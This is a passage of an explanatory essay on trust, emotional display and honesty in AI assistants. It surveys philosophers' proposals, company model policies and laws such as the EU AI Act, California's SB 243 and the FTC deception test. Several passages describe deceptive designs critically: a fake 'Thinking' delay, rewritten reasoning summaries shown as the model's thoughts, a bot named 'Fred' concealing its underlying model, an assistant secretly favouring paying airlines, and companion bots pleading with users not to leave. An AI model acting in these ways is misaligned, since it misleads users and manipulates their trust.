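A humanlike manner might also correct undue distrust. Manzini and colleagues point out that people who refuse to use a good assistant could miss out on education, advice or public services. Distrust could widen existing inequalities if it is concentrated among older people, or among communities that earlier technologies have harmed.

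A company shouldn't assume that distrust is a mistake. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues argue in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) that people have good reason to distrust a system if others are using it against their interests, even if it is well designed. A benefits claimant might rightly distrust an accurate fraud detector run by an agency that ignores appeals. Giving the detector a kind voice would weaken that distrust without fixing the reason for it.

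### When trust in an assistant is justified

Some philosophers think people can rely on AI systems but can't trust them. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, call talk of trust in AI, and in voice assistants particularly, "fundamentally misplaced". A common reason for this view is that trusting someone involves expectations about their motives and commitments, and a machine has neither.

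Manzini and colleagues, who all worked at Google or Google DeepMind, accept that an AI system can't literally betray anyone. They still think the concept of trust applies, because people depend on assistants whose behavior they can't fully predict, and because trust in an assistant is partly trust in the company behind it.

One proposal is that trust in an assistant is justified when four conditions hold: the assistant can do what it is supposed to do, it is aligned with the user's values and interests, its developer has the skill to build a capable assistant, and its developer has the skill, motives and commitments to build an aligned one.

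This requires more than calibrated trust in the system's accuracy. Manzini and colleagues describe a user who thinks of an assistant as a friend that books holidays to suit the user's tastes, when it favors airlines and hotels that have paid for access. The user's trust would be misplaced even if every flight time the assistant gave were correct.

Users can't inspect a developer's motives, so Manzini and colleagues want evidence from the assistant's design, the company's internal practices, and outside bodies such as auditors and regulators. Much of this evidence would be hard to fake, as Liao and Sundar say a good cue should be.

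They accept some humanlike design, such as a friendly AI tutor that encourages a child to work at calculus, if the friendliness doesn't create false beliefs about the tutor's competence or alignment. That condition may be hard to meet, since they also write that a humanlike manner can make an assistant seem to share the user's interests. But a warmer manner did not raise trust overall in most of the chatbot experiments, so a friendly tutor won't necessarily mislead anyone. A developer would have to test it with the children who will use it.

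### Raising trust in a reliable system

A harder case is a system that deserves more trust than it gets. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time, but a wary user rejects many of its answers in favor of their own, which are less accurate. If the user accepts more of the chatbot's answers because it has a pleasant voice, the user is better off, even though the voice has nothing to do with accuracy.

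The gain lasts only while the chatbot is accurate, and the voice sounds just as pleasant on subjects where the chatbot is usually wrong. A competitor with a worse chatbot can license the same voice, and if many do, users will have even less reason to treat a voice as a sign of quality.

Manzini and colleagues distinguish between trust that is justified because the system is trustworthy and trust that is justified because the user has good evidence that it is. If a trustworthy chatbot gains a user's trust through a pleasant voice, that trust is justified only in the first sense. Showing the user the chatbot's record on similar questions could justify it in both.

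A cue that is irrelevant to a system's accuracy is easier to defend when it replaces another irrelevant cue. If people distrust an accurate system because its voice is harsh, a neutral voice lets them judge it on better grounds. Adding a "Thinking" timer to the same system is harder to defend, because it would raise trust by suggesting something false when designers could instead tell users how accurate the system is.

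### Emotions that fit the system

Schwitzgebel and Sebo propose an Emotional Alignment Design Policy, under which designers should make AI systems evoke emotional reactions that fit the systems' capacities and moral status. Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake, as a cat does. The policy concerns what users feel toward a system rather than whether they believe its answers.

Schwitzgebel and Sebo describe three ways users' emotional responses to AI systems can go wrong. Users overshoot if they feel too much for a system. For example, a parent might feel drawn to spend money on a companion chatbot when the children need that money for emergency dental care. Users undershoot if they feel too little. A system with a rich inner life might beg in vain if it could communicate only through the message "Deleting the program will cancel all ongoing tasks. Continue? Y/N". Users can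 also feel the wrong emotion, for instance if a company trains a miserable digital assistant to express satisfaction with a 168-hour work week.

They make an exception for fiction and role-play, where a player may mourn a game character as long as ordinary attitudes return afterward. They also take the charge of paternalism seriously, and suggest that the law might let companies sell clearly labeled, emotionally misaligned systems to adults but not to children.

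The greatest difficulty is that experts disagree about which systems, if any, could have feelings. Schwitzgebel and Sebo answer that a design should convey this uncertainty. Designers could have a model explain, when a user asks, why its moral status is unclear, and they could give more features such as a face and a voice to systems that are more likely to matter morally. The policy is therefore easiest to apply to simple tools, which shouldn't evoke deep sympathy, and gives much less precise guidance for systems whose status is in doubt.

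### Where the proposals conflict

The table applies each position to three displays. The verdicts are inferences from general arguments, since none of these authors discusses exactly these cases.

| Display | Danaher | Sharkey and Sharkey | Manzini and colleagues | Schwitzgebel and Sebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thinking" timer on a finished answer | Deceptive, because records contradict it | Deceptive if believed, wrong if harmful | Ruled out if the model seems more competent than it is | Not covered unless users feel for the system |
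| Companion chatbot that is consistently sympathetic | Usually not deceptive | Deceptive if users believe it cares, wrong if harmful | Acceptable if users don't overestimate its competence or alignment | Flawed if users feel more for it than it warrants |
| Unemotional chatbot that overstates its expertise | Deceptive, because its performance contradicts it | Deceptive if believed, wrong if harmful | Ruled out | Not covered |

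The positions are closest on the timer and the false expert, where someone can check the facts. They differ most on the sympathetic companion. Danaher thinks a person can have a genuine friendship with a robot that behaves like a friend. Schwitzgebel and Sebo would call the same attachment an overshoot if the robot has no more moral status than a toaster, even if it never gives bad advice.

These views conflict in a different way over a robot seal in a care home. Sharkey and Sharkey would judge the seal by whether residents do better or worse with it. The seal is flawed under Schwitzgebel and Sebo's policy if a resident loves it as a living animal, although they allow that other benefits could outweigh the flaw. Manzini and colleagues' judgment would depend largely on whether the seal did what its makers promised and whether the makers meant to serve the residents' interests.

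Schwitzgebel and Sebo also think that if users reliably feel too much for a certain kind of chatbot, a designer may compensate by making it a little colder than would otherwise be fitting. Applied to trust, the same reasoning would let a designer make a good system a little warmer to offset a known prejudice against it. Manzini and colleagues, by contrast, would want users to have evidence that the system was good.

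## Company policies and laws

Companies that develop language models publish documents describing how the models should behave, including when they should sympathize and how they should express doubt. Companies write these documents voluntarily and can change them at any time. Laws are binding, but those written for chatbots are mostly meant to ensure that people know they are talking to a machine.

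### OpenAI's Model Spec

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new text is organized around five values, including honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. The new version drops much of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice.

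An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025) describes in more detail how the company has approached displays. Several of its rules on warmth and conversation were style guidance, so they may no longer apply.

OpenAI gave each rule a level of authority. Users and the businesses that build products on the model could not override a "root" rule, but they could override a "user" rule with an explicit instruction. Hints from context could be enough to override a "guideline".

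The rule against lying was only a user-level rule. In one example, a business tells the model to call itself Fred and to hide that it is based on GPT-4. When a user asks about this directly, the model replies, "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." OpenAI labeled this reply compliant but warned that businesses that use a model to mislead people may be breaking its usage policies.

Under OpenAI's guideline on uncertainty, models were supposed to express doubt whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake could cause serious harm. OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. A hedged guess is better than no answer only if it is right, so whether a model should guess depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much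 harm an error would do.

In another example, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model breaks the rules if it answers that the pill looks like ibuprofen. It should say that it can't read the label and ask for the pill's name.

OpenAI also told models to avoid percentages unless someone asked for them, and to use phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure". These phrases are easy to read but imprecise, since "I think" could mean 60% or 90%. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that such phrases help users when matched to the model's confidence.

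OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters.

### Feelings, warmth and dependence

OpenAI's 2025 Spec told models to be warm but not to pretend to have feelings. In one example, a sad user asks how the model is doing. OpenAI rejected a reply in which the model complains that cosmic rays have been getting it down, as "pretending to have feelings". It also rejected "I don't have feelings, but I can help answer your questions" as unnatural and lacking empathy. The recommended reply includes "Sorry that you're feeling down" and makes no claim about the model's mood.

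"I'm so sorry to hear about the loss of your dad" was also acceptable. But the model was not to tell a lonely user that it wished it could be there to hold them, because that escalates emotional closeness.

The line between being polite and claiming feelings is hard to draw consistently. When a user calls the model their favorite AI, OpenAI's recommended reply includes "it means a lot", which literally reports a feeling. OpenAI also told models not to make confident claims either way about whether they are conscious. The policy makes most sense if users hear such phrases as courtesies. Sharkey and Sharkey are concerned about people who don't, such as young children and some people with dementia.

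OpenAI treated dependence more strictly than warmth. A root rule, which businesses could not turn off, barred models from relationships that undermine a user's capacity or desire for human ones. A separate user-level rule told models to say goodbye when the user did, which many of the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited failed to do.

The rules for teenagers are stricter. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 18, 2026) says that ChatGPT must not talk romantically with users under 18, foster emotional dependence in them, or suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. Users the system estimates to be under 18 get this version automatically. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* quotes further rules from the Spec, including one that models should not imply they have a body.

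Teenagers can still make the chatbot's style warmer and more enthusiastic. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, argue that a warm, customizable voice may affect a teenager emotionally regardless of what the chatbot says about itself. They had not yet tested the product, so this was a hypothesis.

A similar problem arises with adults. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a June 2025 update that gave ChatGPT's voice more realistic pauses and made it better at expressing empathy and sarcasm. A voice can sound emotional without claiming a feeling, so a rule about what a model claims will miss part of the emotional display.

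### Thinking time and summarized reasoning

Companies also decide how long a reasoning model works. According to the same release notes, OpenAI shortened two thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 on January 10, 2026, because users preferred faster responses. The change also reduced the "Extended" setting by mistake, and OpenAI restored it on February 4. Until then, people who chose Extended got less reasoning under the same label. OpenAI adds that thinking times are not directly comparable across models. Even when a "Thinking" label is truthful, users can therefore infer little from it beyond the fact that the model is working.

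The 2025 Spec gives two reasons for hiding a model's full reasoning trace, though users may be shown a summary. The trace may contain content that breaks OpenAI's rules, such as answers the model considered and rejected, and hiding it protects the company's competitive position. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that a smaller model would condense Claude's longer traces, which it said was necessary about 5% of the time.

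The omitted text matters because, as Hao and colleagues' experiments show, a sentence in a trace can change the answer. Both of OpenAI's reasons justify withholding text, but a company could still label the substitute accurately, for example as "Summary of the model's reasoning, written by another model," without revealing trade secrets.

### Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), its equivalent of the Model Spec, on January 21, 2026. The document says it plays a crucial role in training Claude models. It sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people apply to themselves. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* (Mowshowitz) quotes a passage that rules out even white lies, such as claiming to love a gift you dislike. The constitution does not make honesty an absolute rule, but Anthropic wants it to work almost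 like one.

Under the constitution, Claude should also be calibrated about its confidence, and its visible reasoning should reflect the reasoning that actually drives its answers. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who wants working code may not want to learn to write it. Claude can give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, but should show that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

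Anthropic is more open than OpenAI to expressions of emotion. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company thinks it possible that Claude has some kind of consciousness or moral status. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic therefore discourages Claude from masking any internal states it may have, but expects restraint in professional settings.

In an August 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, warned of "seemingly conscious AI", meaning systems that show the outward signs of consciousness whether or not they have any experience. He argued that developers could build such a system within a few years by combining fluent language, an empathetic personality, long memory and claims of subjective experience. Some people would then believe in its inner life so strongly that they would campaign for AI rights and lose touch with reality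 or with other people. Suleyman therefore wants companies to build AI that is useful but shows as few signs of consciousness as possible, and that doesn't claim to suffer or to feel shame or jealousy.

The dispute is partly about which mistake is worse. Training a model to express emotion could mislead users if it feels nothing, but training it to deny feelings it might have could also mislead them and hide a moral problem. Suleyman sees no evidence that current systems are conscious and considers the social harm of the illusion of consciousness more pressing. His argument is strongest against claims of suffering and much weaker against phrases like "I'm so sorry to hear that", which people say even to strangers out of politeness.

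In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability and autonomy, according to THE Journal. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so the draft did not describe how its current products behaved.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Article 5, which has applied since February 2, 2025, bans certain uses of AI outright. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but a technique is illegal only if it passes several further tests:

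- It has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior.
- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that distort behavior by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic circumstances, again where significant harm is likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

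These tests exclude most ordinary displays. A chatbot that pleads with a lonely user not to leave may be manipulative, but a regulator would have to show significant harm, and an extra minute of chatting is unlikely to count. The case would be much stronger if a companion chatbot used the same pleas to persuade a vulnerable user to spend their savings.

Under the timetable in the 2024 text, Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The information must be clear and given no later than the first interaction. The article also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Neither duty covers how a system expresses confidence or feeling.

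European regulators can also use older laws. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million for breaching privacy law. The EU's general ban on misleading commercial practices covers companies' claims about AI products.

### California, China and the Federal Trade Commission

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service.

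If a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human, its operator must give clear notice that it is AI. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are not talking to a person. Operators must have a protocol for handling conversations about suicide. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law does not prohibit chatbots from expressing affection.

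China's internet regulator proposed broader rules in a draft published for comment in December 2025. The draft covers services that imitate human personality, ways of thinking and styles of communication, and that interact with users emotionally. Providers would have to make clear to users that they are talking to AI, remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. The draft would also ban emotional manipulation and false promises that seriously affect users' behavior. The rule on leaving addresses the same conduct as the companion-app audit. These draft terms may not match what providers must now do.

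The United States has a much older and more general rule. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. In a 1983 policy statement, the Commission (FTC) explained that a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
- The consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

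The FTC doesn't need to prove a company intended to deceive anyone, so outsiders can apply its test more easily than Liao and Sundar's truthfulness condition.

The FTC has used this power against exaggerated claims about AI. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 the agency acted against Workado, which had advertised an AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC said tests had found it only 53% accurate on general text. In September 2025 the agency also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, ordering seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to provide information without accusing them of wrongdoing.

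Under the same test, breaking a company's published promise about how its chatbot behaves could be deceptive if customers reasonably relied on that promise. Such a case would be harder to make against OpenAI, which has repeatedly said that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

### Three displays under these rules

None of these rules was written for a "Thinking" timer. The table applies them to three displays in a chatbot that identifies itself as AI. The entries are inferences from the rules' wording, not rulings by a court or regulator. The Model Spec entries are based on the 2025 version.

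| Rule | Fixed delay labeled "Thinking" | Rewritten summary presented as the model's thoughts | Scripted "I'm so sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Not directly, because the interface produces it | Allows summaries but doesn't settle how to label them | Allowed as a courtesy, but not to escalate closeness |
| Claude's constitution | Not directly | Asks for faithful reasoning, but a separate model may write the summary | Rules out white lies in what Claude itself writes |
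| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Only if it distorts a decision and significant harm is likely | Same test | Same test, easier to meet with vulnerable users |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Requires only notice that the system is AI | Requires notice, and marking of AI-generated text | Requires only notice |
| California's SB 243 | No | No | No, beyond notice in a companion chatbot that could pass for human |
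| China's December 2025 draft | Probably not, without emotional interaction | Probably not, without emotional interaction | Yes in a companion service, if manipulative |
| FTC deception test | Yes, if it misleads and is material | Yes, if the label misleads and is material | Rarely, unless it supports a false claim that matters to customers |

The FTC's deception test fits the timer best, because a reasonable user could believe the false message that the model is still working. It is harder to show that this false impression is material, meaning that it affects what people do. In Tan and colleagues' study, longer waits did not detectably change trust or copying, but most of Buell and Norton's participants preferred a slower travel site that displayed its work to an instant one. Materiality would be easiest to prove if a company charged extra for a "thinking" mode that only added a delay.

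Whether the summary misleads users depends mostly on its label. The heading "Summary of reasoning" is accurate if the text summarizes the trace fairly, but "The model's exact thoughts" is false if another model rewrote the text. The false heading would matter more to an engineer looking for the cause of an error than to someone who never opens the panel. Even under an accurate heading, a summary could mislead by leaving out a decisive step, and an outsider would need the full trace to discover the omission.

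Rules for models also have a weakness when a business tells the model to express sympathy. In another example from the 2025 Spec, a shop tells its customer-service model to use empathetic language when refusing refunds, and to keep that instruction secret. The Spec recommends that the model tell customers it can't authorize refunds and not mention the instruction about empathy. A customer could receive an apology that the shop ordered in advance and have no way of finding out. This may be no worse than a call-center script, but the customer would be mistaken to believe that the apology reflected a judgment about their own case.

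In the message "I'm so sorry, we've fixed the problem," the second half is a factual claim. If the company hasn't fixed the problem and customers keep paying because they believe it has, the FTC's test could apply, however sincere the apology sounds.

### Knowing that it is AI and knowing how reliable it is

A notice that reads "You are talking to an AI" matters when someone might otherwise believe that a person is listening. But the notice is the same for a chatbot that is right 55% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time. The person asking about ibuprofen probably already knows that the answer comes from a machine, and needs to know how often the chatbot is wrong about drug interactions. For users who follow the "machine heuristic" that Liao and Sundar describe, the notice could even raise trust.

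The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as certain medical devices, to state each system's level of accuracy in its instructions for use. Those instructions go to the organization that deploys the system, such as a hospital, and not necessarily to the patient. General chatbots usually fall outside the high-risk category. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

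The Workado case shows the limits of the American approach. A company that advertises 98% accuracy must have evidence for it, and the FTC can punish the company if the figure is false. It is much harder for the FTC to make a company publish an accurate figure if it hasn't advertised one.

Company policy goes a little further than these laws. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec in August 2026. But the section is an instruction about how a model should talk, and a model can follow it without telling users any measured error rate.

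A law requiring every chatbot to display one accuracy figure could mislead people who ask rare questions. Suppose a chatbot is right on 95% of common drug questions and 60% of rare ones, and 90% of the questions it gets are common. Its overall accuracy is (0.9 × 95%) + (0.1 × 60%) = 91.5%. Someone with a rare question who trusted that figure would overtrust the answer by 31.5 percentage points. In Lee and See's terms, users' trust would be well calibrated on average but have poor resolution.

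Separate figures for different subjects would help more if people noticed them. Many participants in Kellij and Kerstholt's experiment did not remember the single figure they were given. A regulator considering such a rule could first test whether people who see the figures accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.
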